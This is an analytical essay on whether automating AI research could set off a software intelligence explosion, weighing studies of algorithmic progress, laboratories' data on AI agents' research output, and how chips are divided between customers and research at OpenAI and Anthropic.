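Some discoveries help little without more chips. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without the field's main innovations and measured how much compute each one saved. Together, these innovations made a small model about eight times as efficient as an LSTM, a kind of neural network that was common for language before 2017. Adding other researchers' estimates for innovations they hadn't tested still gave less than a hundredfold gain. An earlier study of published models had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

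Scale explains most of the difference. The main innovation was the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and its advantage over the LSTM grew with the size of the training run. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extending the trend to the amount of compute typical for notable models in 2023 gives a factor of about 350, even for an early transformer recipe.

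A better balance between the size of a model and the amount of training data also paid off more at large scale. By this reckoning, the two changes account for 88 percent of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. (The percentage is on a logarithmic scale, where gains that multiply each other can be added up.)

If future discoveries are similar, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips will get less out of its AI researchers than past progress suggests. The most important ideas may look unimpressive in small tests, and a laboratory that recognises them still needs large training runs to benefit. A research-first laboratory that gave up revenue, and so had fewer chips than its rival, could run fewer experiments and would gain less from the same discovery. The finding also weakens the ECI calculation, which assumes that better algorithms and more compute are interchangeable.

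However, the largest transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), which is tiny by today's standards. The figures for 2023 are extrapolations, and the experiments don't cover better training data or more recent advances in reinforcement learning.

Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large scale but suggest a different reason for it. Companies were buying more chips every year, so researchers had little incentive to look for methods that work well on a fixed number. An AI assigned to improve itself on fixed hardware would have that incentive and might find methods that people never looked for, though nobody knows how many exist.

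### Easy gains and research judgement

AI is likely to speed up some parts of model-building much more than others, and the slower parts then limit overall progress. Suppose training has two necessary steps that each use 50 units of compute. If AI cuts one step to 5 units, the total falls from 100 to 55. Cutting that step further, to 0.5 units, lowers the total only to 50.5. The burst of progress soon stops unless AI also improves the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Spurts can also end at a ceiling, since software that already gets half of the possible performance out of a chip can at most double that performance.

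They expect AI to help most with ideas that take few resources to test, such as ways to make a finished model run faster, and least with ideas that take many, such as new architectures. This would weaken the loop, because a single change of architecture, from the LSTM to the transformer, accounts for 72 percent of the progress in the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues.

METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, paid for AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress had more or less stopped by the time METR had spent a few thousand dollars on a run. Further spending brought larger gains from human contributors, whose labour cost about $2,500 for each one percent of speed-up. The agents' results fit the idea that AI quickly finds the easy gains and then struggles, but they are weak evidence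 about what a laboratory could achieve with a large budget, because they come from a single run on one small problem.

Judgement could be the hardest bottleneck to remove. If an AI can write and run experiments but cannot tell which ones are worth the computing power, making it faster gives human researchers more experiments to choose from. Simple growth models leave out judgement because they count research labour as a single quantity. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that in such a model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of the original GPT models. The same mistake makes an intelligence explosion driven by many copies of a mediocre AI look too easy.

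### The dispute over a software-driven explosion

The best-known case that AI could overcome these obstacles is Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, March 2025). By a software intelligence explosion, they mean runaway progress from better algorithms, data and training methods, without more chips. They start by assuming an AI that can do all of AI research. A company could then run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, so progress would speed up immediately.

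Whether progress would keep speeding up depends on the return to research. They estimate this return by comparing improvements in software with growth in the number of researchers, and conclude that software has probably improved fast enough for the speedup to continue. Tadepalli gives their range for the return as 1 to 4 and lists central estimates from other work, including 0.83 for computer chess, 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models.

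Small differences in the return matter a lot. If AI does all the research, the number of chips is fixed and nothing else limits progress, each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, but the next doubling also takes more work. If the first doubling takes twelve months and the return is 1.89, the second takes under nine months and the third about six. With the figure for chess, the second takes about fourteen months and the third about sixteen. Progress is heading for an explosion in the first case but keeps slowing down in the second, even with all the research automated.

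A follow-up by Davidson and Houlden, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, also accounts for the initial speed-up, the diminishing value of extra researchers working in parallel and the distance to the ultimate limits of software. Its summary on the Alignment Forum offers estimates that are openly guesses: about a 60 percent chance that an explosion would squeeze more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would squeeze in more than ten.

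Eth and Davidson anticipated the objection about experiments, and Forethought replies that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for each experiment and training run, so the same chips can do more and more of them. This is true if the experiments stay the same size. But a laboratory normally uses better algorithms to build a more capable model, and if its experiments have to resemble that model, they need more compute too. Whitfill and Wu note that better algorithms then leave the number of near-frontier experiments unchanged, because they make the compute for experiments and the compute for training go further by the same proportion. The disagreement is therefore about whether small experiments remain informative as models improve. The importance of scale in past discoveries is a reason to doubt that they will, though an AI that was unusually good at predicting the results of large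 experiments from small ones would make it more likely.

In a middle case, experiments and labour partly replace each other. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, considers a version in which computing power has about two-thirds of the influence on research output, according to an automatically generated summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. Adding AI researchers then affects only the remaining third, so the effective return is a third of the usual estimate. For an explosion, the usual estimate would have to be above 3 instead of above 1. Only the top of Eth and Davidson's range is that high, and none of the central estimates in Tadepalli's list are.

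Tadepalli's model assumes that AI can initially do only some research tasks, rather than all of them, and that every task is necessary. An explosion then requires two kinds of progress. Capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, has to grow fast enough that the human-only tasks don't hold everything back. Efficiency, the amount of work that AI does per unit of compute, also has to grow fast enough, because otherwise the laboratory only spreads the same computing power over more tasks. Each kind of progress has its own return, and both returns must exceed one.

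Tadepalli's best estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, so efficiency barely meets its condition. Because the inputs are so uncertain, Tadepalli also drew them at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion. The model covers only AI replacing human thinking. It leaves out shortages of compute for experiments or training, which could stop an explosion even when both conditions hold.

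Tadepalli's comfortable figure for capability also relies on the generous assumption that AI can automate a task once it is short enough. Based on METR's time horizons, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the research work that only people could do before. But deciding which experiment to run may take an expert only an hour and still be harder for an AI than a week of programming. If so, longer time horizons overstate how much research AI can take over.

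Tadepalli's results don't contradict the finding that AI adds too little to research at present. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is strong enough today, whereas Tadepalli asks where recent trends would lead if they continued. A laboratory's loop could remain too weak for years and still become strong enough if those trends held.

In 80 percent of Tadepalli's draws, efficiency is the weaker of the two. Knowing its true growth rate would also remove more of the uncertainty than knowing all the other inputs together. Efficiency here means the cost of running a model, which determines how many AI researchers a laboratory can afford to run. Research-first laboratories have no special advantage in reducing this cost, because product-led laboratories pay it every time a customer asks a question and so have a strong reason to reduce it too.

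## How much AI research AI does today

Any forecast of the feedback loop depends on how much AI adds to research today, and until recently hardly anyone outside the laboratories could tell. In September 2026 OpenAI published measurements of how its researchers use AI agents, and it published more in November. Anthropic released its own index in September and gave METR eleven weeks of access to internal data. Many of these figures measure how much work AI does, which is easier to measure than progress. But a laboratory's agents can do ten times as much work without its models improving ten times as fast.

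### Agents at work in OpenAI

At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, OpenAI reported, the median had passed $600 a day at the prices it charges outsiders. In October it was $2,400, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth a day, up from about $7,000 in August. (OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and the people who build its infrastructure.)

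OpenAI also measures how long its agents run, counting eight hours of continuous operation as one agent-workday. Before June, its agents together ran for fewer hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday. For October, Infobae reported 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, eleven times as many as in May. If staff work five days a week, that is about eight agent-workdays per working day.

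eWeek, in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, points out that such figures show how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Two-thirds of the researchers had four or more agents running at once at peak times, and an agent that watches a training run overnight may log a whole workday without contributing an idea.

Larger multiples can be even less informative. The Free Press Journal, in *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*, reported a 124-fold rise since December in the typical research employee's output. This presumably refers to the text and code that agents generate for that person, since nobody claims that OpenAI makes discoveries 124 times as fast. In July, OpenAI also reported a hundredfold rise in the share of its research compute that it uses to run coding models. This is less dramatic than it sounds, because a share can't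 exceed 100 percent, so this one must have started at 1 percent or less. If it started at 0.05 percent, it reached only 5 percent, leaving nearly all the research chips for experiments and training.

Some of the agents' work clearly replaces human effort. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix broken experiments. Attendance declined during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also ran more experiments each, and the number per active experimenter reached a record in August. OpenAI notes that this rise coincided with wider use of Codex, its coding agent, but also that the company had significantly more computing power than in 2025. The added computing power would have allowed more experiments even without Codex.

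### How often the agents succeed

To judge the quality of this work, OpenAI sorts the tasks researchers delegate by how long each would take a person, and uses an AI classifier to assess the outcomes. The September analysis excluded tasks without a clear outcome, which probably removed some of the more open-ended research. It also counted successes with human help, and people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. In November, OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in October, up from 23 percent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent.

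The agents are much better at some kinds of work than others. Without help, they completed 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35 percent of those that involved launching them. The Russian technology site ixbt.com, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), also reports success rates of 72 percent for answering technical questions and 29 percent for building the environments in which models are trained and tested. The lowest rate, 25 percent, was for writing the software that runs finished models.

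With differences this large, the average success rate can rise even if the agents don't improve. Suppose researchers delegate equal numbers of monitoring tasks and serving-software tasks, so that the average is 52 percent. If they learn to delegate three monitoring tasks for every serving-software task, the average rises to about 65 percent with the same agents. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. The success rates could also understate the agents' improvement, because people tend to give harder work to an agent they trust. In September OpenAI found researchers delegating longer and higher-level tasks more often.

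The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses a stricter standard, the length of task at which agents succeed 80 percent of the time. He estimates about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. On METR's benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview had already reached four hours at this success rate in early 2026, and extrapolations to newer models are 33 times Naam's figure for OpenAI.

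Part of the gap arises because METR measures how long tasks take generally skilled programmers, and a specialist in the field may be up to ten times as fast. Naam attributes much of the rest to the messiness of real work, which benchmarks with clear right answers leave out.

OpenAI's success rates fit his estimate fairly well. In October, the success rate fell by only 11 percentage points when task length doubled. If it changes at the same pace for shorter tasks, it would reach 80 percent only on tasks as short as about 20 minutes.

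Naam also finds that the 80 percent figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Progress on long tasks looks much faster, since agents succeeded more often at four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than they had at tasks half as long in March. So they sometimes complete much longer tasks but still fail too often at short ones.

How much this unreliability matters depends on how easily people can spot a failure. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort*, OpenAI credits its model GPT-5.6 Sol with helping to cut the cost of serving its models by 20 percent, although its agents succeed least often on serving software. Engineers can time a new version of a program and discard it if it is slower, so one success in four attempts may be enough. An agent that analyses an experiment wrongly can take up more of a researcher's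 time than it saves, because someone has to read the analysis closely to find the mistake.

### Who has the ideas

High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents wrote in the period to August. In November, OpenAI described where the core ideas behind its two latest flagship models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, pretraining researchers credited people with every core idea they named, while AI helped implement those ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the same day as the November report, some of these researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited it with key insights. Another said the main idea was human but worked well only after a change that Codex suggested. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for either model.

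These are a few researchers' recollections of their own work. It can be hard to say after a long conversation who had an idea, and people may give themselves too much of the credit. Even so, the change between two models released about two and a half months apart is notable, because AI had contributed less to ideas than to any other part of research.

Researchers told OpenAI that the agents still lack research taste and produce "AI slop" that someone has to check closely before a large run. The success rates on delegated tasks hardly measure this taste, because a researcher has already chosen each task. One pretraining researcher claimed to be better than the models at judging which ideas deserve attention, but had no confidence that this would last.

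### What the agents are worth to researchers

OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its headcount.

A rough calculation turns these answers into a speed-up. In a model of research that Ho and Whitfill consider, computing power has two-thirds of the influence on output and labour has one-third. Losing 30 percent of the computing power would cut output to 79 percent of its previous level, because 0.7 to the power of two-thirds is 0.79. If losing the agents would be equally bad, having them raises output by about 27 percent. If losing them would instead be as bad as losing 40 percent of headcount, the gain is about 19 percent. Both gains are far smaller than one might expect from the hours that agents run,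 though the estimates would change if labour mattered more than this model assumes.

The answers are also guesses, and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial by METR in spring 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked through 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. They were 19 percent slower with AI but believed it had made them 20 percent faster, according to Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast*. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the misjudgement is still relevant. METR (2026) cited its earlier research on this when it reviewed a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. It concluded that the survey provided little evidence, partly because so few people had answered and partly because of how Anthropic had framed the questions.

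OpenAI avoids some of this difficulty by asking researchers how they would trade the agents against chips and colleagues, whose value researchers know from experience. In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. This is strong evidence that the agents are useful, but a preference can't show how useful they are.

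OpenAI has also assessed how much its models can help build new AI. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was the company's first public model to receive a "High" rating for AI self-improvement.

### The share that Claude leads

Anthropic reported in September that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. "Led" means that the model can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. No task that Anthropic measured ran entirely without people. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings, so the figures could be too high if those models tend to overrate AI's work.

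If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 35 percent faster. Supervision takes time, so the real gain from those tasks is smaller. But Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, which the index doesn't count. An AI that leads none of the work could therefore still speed up a laboratory's research a lot. Even if it led a quarter of the work, the hardest part could take as long as ever.

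### Whether the models are improving faster

If AI is speeding up research a lot, new models should improve faster than before. According to ixbt.com, the frontier models that OpenAI tracks have gained 16.4 ECI points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index. Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's figure is 17 percent higher, a small difference given that its agents ran eleven times as many hours in October as in May. The comparison is loose because the figures come from different versions of the index and start at different times.

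However, an average over more than a year can hide a recent acceleration. If OpenAI's figure covers fifteen months and progress ran at 14 points a year for the first ten, it would have had to run at about 21 points a year for the last five to produce the overall average. That would be a 50 percent acceleration since the agents became heavily used. The published average is also compatible with a small, steady improvement due more to extra chips than to agents.

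In late November OpenAI published another measure, the pretraining loss of its models, which shows how badly they predict text they haven't seen. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss was about the same for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, but had improved greatly by GPT-6.2. Agents may have contributed to the improvement, but they can hardly have started it, because it began with GPT-5.3 in early 2026, when the median researcher still made little use of them. Larger training runs and better data would also lower the loss. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that it had little text to test the models on.

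The evidence from Anthropic is stronger. METR examined the company's data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 members of staff. Scores on the main public measure, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR is a little more cautious overall. It thinks Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

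METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considers this number very uncertain. If the number is right, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. That would mean AI makes Anthropic's overall progress about 1.6 times as fast.

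In informal polls in October, Anthropic's employees gave a far higher figure for their own work, estimating on average that the most capable internal model made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree. The two figures needn't conflict. If 40 percent of the research process went 12 times as fast and the rest didn't change, the whole process would be about 1.6 times as fast.

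In *AI 2027*'s calculations, better algorithms provide half of normal progress, so making overall progress 1.6 times as fast requires algorithmic progress to be 2.2 times as fast. In the scenario, Agent-1 could double the pace of algorithmic progress by January 2027, while the newer Agent-2 tripled it. Anthropic would therefore be roughly on the scenario's schedule. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers Anthropic several months ahead, which is easier to defend if AI caused the whole acceleration.

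### Doubts about Anthropic's acceleration

The acceleration is clear only in Anthropic's internal data. Mowshowitz notes that, from its public models alone, one could argue that its pace hadn't changed, apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos. An earlier estimate in the technical documentation of Claude Haiku 5.5 was 1.7. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

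The baseline also matters. METR warns that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast by comparison. Naam argues that much of the publicly visible acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals. A company that is behind can improve quickly by adopting methods others already use, but only until it catches up.

Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, but leave open how much AI contributed. Their finding doesn't contradict METR, which ruled out only an acceleration in training compute. Anthropic could also have sped up by hiring more researchers or buying more chips for experiments. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, with AI's contribution growing since.

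Anthropic's index also concentrates on tasks whose answers a program or person can check, the kind of task that current training improves most. Progress on less well-defined work could be slower. But METR says the index has sometimes understated growth in the models' real-world effects, and some of the growth rates METR saw had risen further in recent months.

Outsiders can't settle these questions, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but thought it "hard to say exactly how much". METR accepts no payment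 for its work, though the companies it evaluates give it access to their models. It acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

Even so, METR is the only outside organisation to have examined a leading laboratory's pace in this much detail, and some of its staff had not expected to find much acceleration. Its estimate therefore deserves more weight than the companies' counts of agent-hours or their employees' opinions. Most of the evidence is consistent with AI speeding up work at Anthropic by somewhere between 20% and 100%. The public figures for OpenAI are consistent with a speed-up of anywhere from very little to about 50%.

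Anthropic expects to soon reach a threshold at which AI doubles the company's pace of progress, according to Naam. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks, from her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, that the company has already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The disagreement may be partly about how much of the speedup is due to AI. Anthropic's total pace has roughly doubled, but if AI is responsible for only 80 percent of the increase, AI alone has not doubled it.

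A doubling would also not show that the loop sustains itself, which requires each extra ECI point to add more than about 15 percent to research effort. Anthropic has published too little to tell whether each point adds that much.

METR understands that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training (Boston 25 News, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". METR saw no evidence that algorithms, data, or the compute for training and experiments would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next twelve months. It has little confidence in that conclusion because its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

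## Dividing chips and staff between customers and research

METR tentatively concluded that a shortage of compute won't seriously hold Anthropic back over the next year, but more chips would still let a laboratory test more ideas. The quickest way to get them is to stop answering customers' requests, though the gain depends on how many of the laboratory's chips customers use.

### How many chips customers use

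Epoch AI's figures for 2024, $1.8 billion for serving and $5 billion for research and development, imply that customers used 26 percent of OpenAI's computing. The $5 billion is partly a guess. Press reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but OpenAI had spread the research cost over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years and so doubled the $1 billion. Had it assumed three, the customers' share would be 23 percent. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI spent $2.4 billion on serving and hosting that year, which would make the customers' share 32 percent. A share of 29 percent is a reasonable middle value.

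Customers took a much larger share in 2025. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI divided its computing roughly evenly between research and serving, when around a billion people were using its products. Sevilla and colleagues put serving at about 40 percent. OpenAI's audited accounts fit the lower figure a little better. According to TechSpot, the company's cost of revenue, which is mostly the cost of running its models for users, was $7.5 billion, and $10.59 billion of its research spending went to Microsoft. If both sums went only to computing, serving customers took 41 percent of the total. But OpenAI also rented chips from other companies, and it may have counted some of the cost of serving free users as marketing, so the accounts can't confirm either estimate.

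Free users were expensive for OpenAI, which spent over $8 billion on serving its models in 2025, only about $4.5 billion of it on paying users.

The newest figures come from Anthropic's IPO prospectus. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of it. The outlet estimates that free access to Claude took up to another 7 percent, which leaves at least 66 percent for training, research and the staff's own use of Claude. A year earlier, paying customers alone had taken up to 44 percent.

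The share of OpenAI's computing spending that goes to serving customers may be falling too. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports a projected serving cost of $14.1 billion for 2026, or 28 percent of the roughly $50 billion OpenAI has committed to computing this year. The percentage is rough because the two forecasts may not cover the same things.

Anthropic's customers take a smaller share of its chips even though they buy far more. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, its revenue grew 14-fold while the cost of serving customers grew only 2.3-fold. More efficient models and chips explain some of this gap. Anthropic also had too few chips to meet demand, and its serving costs would have risen further if it had had more.

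### The most that moving chips can give

If a laboratory uses a share *s* of its chips to serve customers, the remaining 1 − *s* is left for research. A laboratory that stops serving customers can use all its chips for research, which multiplies its research compute by 1/(1 − *s*). If *s* is 29 percent, this factor is 1/0.71, or about 1.4.

Increasing research compute by a factor of 1.4 by ending customer service is a modest gain in such a fast-growing industry. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, while the electrical capacity of its data centres tripled each year. If a laboratory's chips triple or quadruple every year and research keeps the same share of them, its research compute grows by a factor of 1.4 in three to four months. Ending service would therefore give the laboratory that increase three to four months early.

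How much extra chips speed up research depends on the elasticity of research pace with respect to compute. If the elasticity is 1, doubling research compute doubles the pace at which a laboratory improves its algorithms. If it is 0.5, doubling compute raises the pace by 41 percent. Nobody has measured the elasticity, and economists still disagree about how much a shortage of experiments limits research, so the table shows results for both values. The table counts free users as customers.

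| Company and period | Customers' share of chips | Research compute if service ends | Equivalent growth in chips | Research speed at elasticity 0.5 | Research speed at elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 29% | × 1.41 | 3–4 months | × 1.19 | × 1.41 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 50% | × 2.00 | 6–8 months | × 1.41 | × 2.00 |
| OpenAI, 2026 (projected) | 28% | × 1.39 | 3–4 months | × 1.18 | × 1.39 |
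| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 34% | × 1.51 | about 4 months | × 1.23 | × 1.51 |

These speeds apply to algorithms, which *AI 2027* counts as half of normal progress. Anthropic's total progress would therefore be 11 to 25 percent faster, a gain of one and a half to three months over a year. Anthropic could also make its training runs 50 percent larger. That would be a one-off gain of about two months, because the extra chips equal four months of growth and chips account for only half of progress. Altogether, Anthropic would be roughly three to five months further ahead after a year than if it had kept its customers.

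The AI Futures Project estimates that the top American companies are at most two months apart, so a lead of that size would matter in the race between them, but much less for predicting whether superhuman AI will arrive in 2028 or 2035. The calculation also gives an upper bound, because it assumes that Anthropic could keep buying chips at the same rate without revenue from customers.

A less drastic option is for a laboratory to stop serving only its free users. At OpenAI in 2025, this would have raised research compute by 30 to 50 percent, depending on whether serving took 40 or 50 percent of the chips. At Anthropic in 2026, it would have added about 11 percent at most. The policy would therefore have helped research far more at OpenAI, which has the popular free chatbot, although free users also bring in some revenue, since some later subscribe and OpenAI now shows advertisements to others.

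The formula also works for partial shifts. In Dean's forecast for OpenBrain, the customers' share of chips falls from 28 to 13 percent, which raises the share for research and training from 72 to 87 percent, a relative gain of 21 percent. Anthropic has already made a shift of about this size. Between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, the share of its computing spending that went to training, research and internal use rose from about 52 to 66 percent. That alone would have raised spending on these uses by a factor of 1.3. Because total computing spending also rose 3.8-fold, spending on them grew nearly fivefold, with most of the increase due to growth in the whole budget.

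### Larger training runs or more experiments

A lab could put the extra chips into final training runs instead of spreading them evenly over all research. In 2024 OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on serving customers and about $500 million on the final training runs of its released models. If it had put all of the serving money into those runs, they could have been 4.6 times as large. That is more than a year's growth, with chips tripling or quadrupling each year.

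However, OpenAI could have taken the chips for this from its other research, which used far more than the final runs, instead of from customers. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies. Final training runs took 22.6 percent of research computing at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 percent at OpenAI. All three companies could have trained much larger models without taking chips from customers, so they presumably thought experiments were a better use of the chips.

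Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments because they can copy what already works. In that case, a leader would gain more than a follower from extra experimental compute. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's share doesn't. Without its video models, MiniMax's share would be 12.2 percent, about the same as Z.ai's. Three companies aren't enough to tell whether the idea is right.

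Customers can also limit a training run by making the company hurry. OpenAI used less computing power to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though its total spending on research computing was growing, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI could have used more computing power for GPT-5, but probably chose not to because that would have taken longer and market pressure was strong. A research-first laboratory might therefore have more freedom to let a promising run continue for another three months, a benefit that the formula leaves out. Competition between laboratories would take away some of that freedom even if none of them had customers.

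### How easily chips move

The formula holds only if chips can move from customers to research. Anthropic describes its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware, but doesn't disclose how it divides it. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports, citing a source, that Anthropic schedules training around the hours when customers are busiest. If so, research already uses some of the customers' chips outside those hours, and ending service would free somewhat fewer chips than the size of the serving fleet suggests.

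OpenAI's decision to restrict Astra for security reasons in August 2026 shows how chips move within research. Within a week, Astra-class models lost 59.2 percent of their reinforcement learning chips, while other model classes gained 17.2 percent. OpenAI calculated that this gain offset about 85 percent of the loss.

Together, these percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in these experiments. The other models would have needed to be using nearly three times as many for a 17.2 percent rise to offset so much of the loss. The total fell by only about 2 percent, and OpenAI's researchers moved about an eighth of the chips to other work in a single week.

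The researchers moved quickly because they were already running similar experiments on other models. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had shut down the software service that its training runs depended on, then restored it with tighter restrictions. The computing used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. A company can reassign chips within days if the surrounding software works, but the chips can sit idle if it doesn't. Moving chips from customers to research would fall somewhere between these cases, because answering millions of short requests requires different software from training a model.

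Chips can also stay busy on less useful experiments. Before the restriction, researchers could have run the extra experiments on other models but chose to work on Astra, probably because they expected to learn more from it. Chips taken from customers would likewise go to experiments that hadn't been good enough to get chips before. This is a reason to prefer an elasticity below 1, at least until AI can supply many more good ideas than people do.

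### The dispute at OpenAI

Researchers inside AI laboratories compete for scarce chips. At OpenAI, they apply to top executives for computing "credits". According to employees' accounts in The Irish Times, first reported by the Financial Times, executives often refused requests over several months from people who didn't work on language models, or granted them too little computing power to show whether an idea worked. The teams behind the video generator Sora and the image generator DALL-E also felt neglected, because their work was less relevant to ChatGPT. One person said OpenAI had wound down other projects unrelated to language models.

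The newspaper linked three departures to this shift, but only Jerry Tworek's was clearly about resources. Andrea Vallone had worked on protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT, an assignment that two people called "impossible". The economist Tom Cunningham suggested that OpenAI's economic research was becoming promotional.

Even the case of Tworek, who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning models, is ambiguous. According to people familiar with the dispute, Pachocki, the chief scientist, disagreed with his approach to continual learning and thought the existing design of language models was more promising. A research-first laboratory would also have to turn down ideas its chief scientist didn't believe in. The need to support ChatGPT may have made executives less patient with unusual research, but a purely scientific disagreement could have ended the same way.

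Mark Chen's reply that long-term foundational research still gets most of OpenAI's computing is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate unless he defines such research broadly. If all research and development used only about half of the chips in 2025, foundational research could have had a majority only if nearly all of that work counted as foundational. Even if serving customers used only 40 percent of the chips, more than five-sixths of the research would have to count. Chen may have been describing early 2026, when the customers' share was probably lower. Or he may have included most of the work on language models, which his critics would call product development. He mentioned "hundreds of bottom-up projects" on long-term questions, but those projects could have had very few chips.

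The "code red" that Altman declared in December 2025 is weaker evidence of a conflict between research and products. Google's Gemini 3 had just beaten OpenAI's models on independent benchmarks, and Altman told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* reports that OpenAI paused work on advertising, shopping tools, health agents and an assistant called Pulse. OpenAI also held daily calls and encouraged employees to transfer temporarily to ChatGPT. All the paused projects listed were products, so the order mainly moved people from future products to the existing one, though researchers may have lost time too. The pause was also short, at least for advertising, which OpenAI was introducing to some users by late January.

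### Choices in favour of research

OpenAI later closed Sora. Sevilla and colleagues roughly estimate that making videos with Sora 2 cost about $250 million in late 2025, or 6 percent of what OpenAI spent on running all its models between August and December. Sora 2 was available for only part of that time, so its share while it was running was higher. Closing it freed a useful number of chips, though far fewer than ChatGPT uses. TechSpot describes the closure as part of a tighter focus on products for developers and businesses. The chips may have gone to serving those customers, so the closure is a doubtful example of a company choosing research over products.

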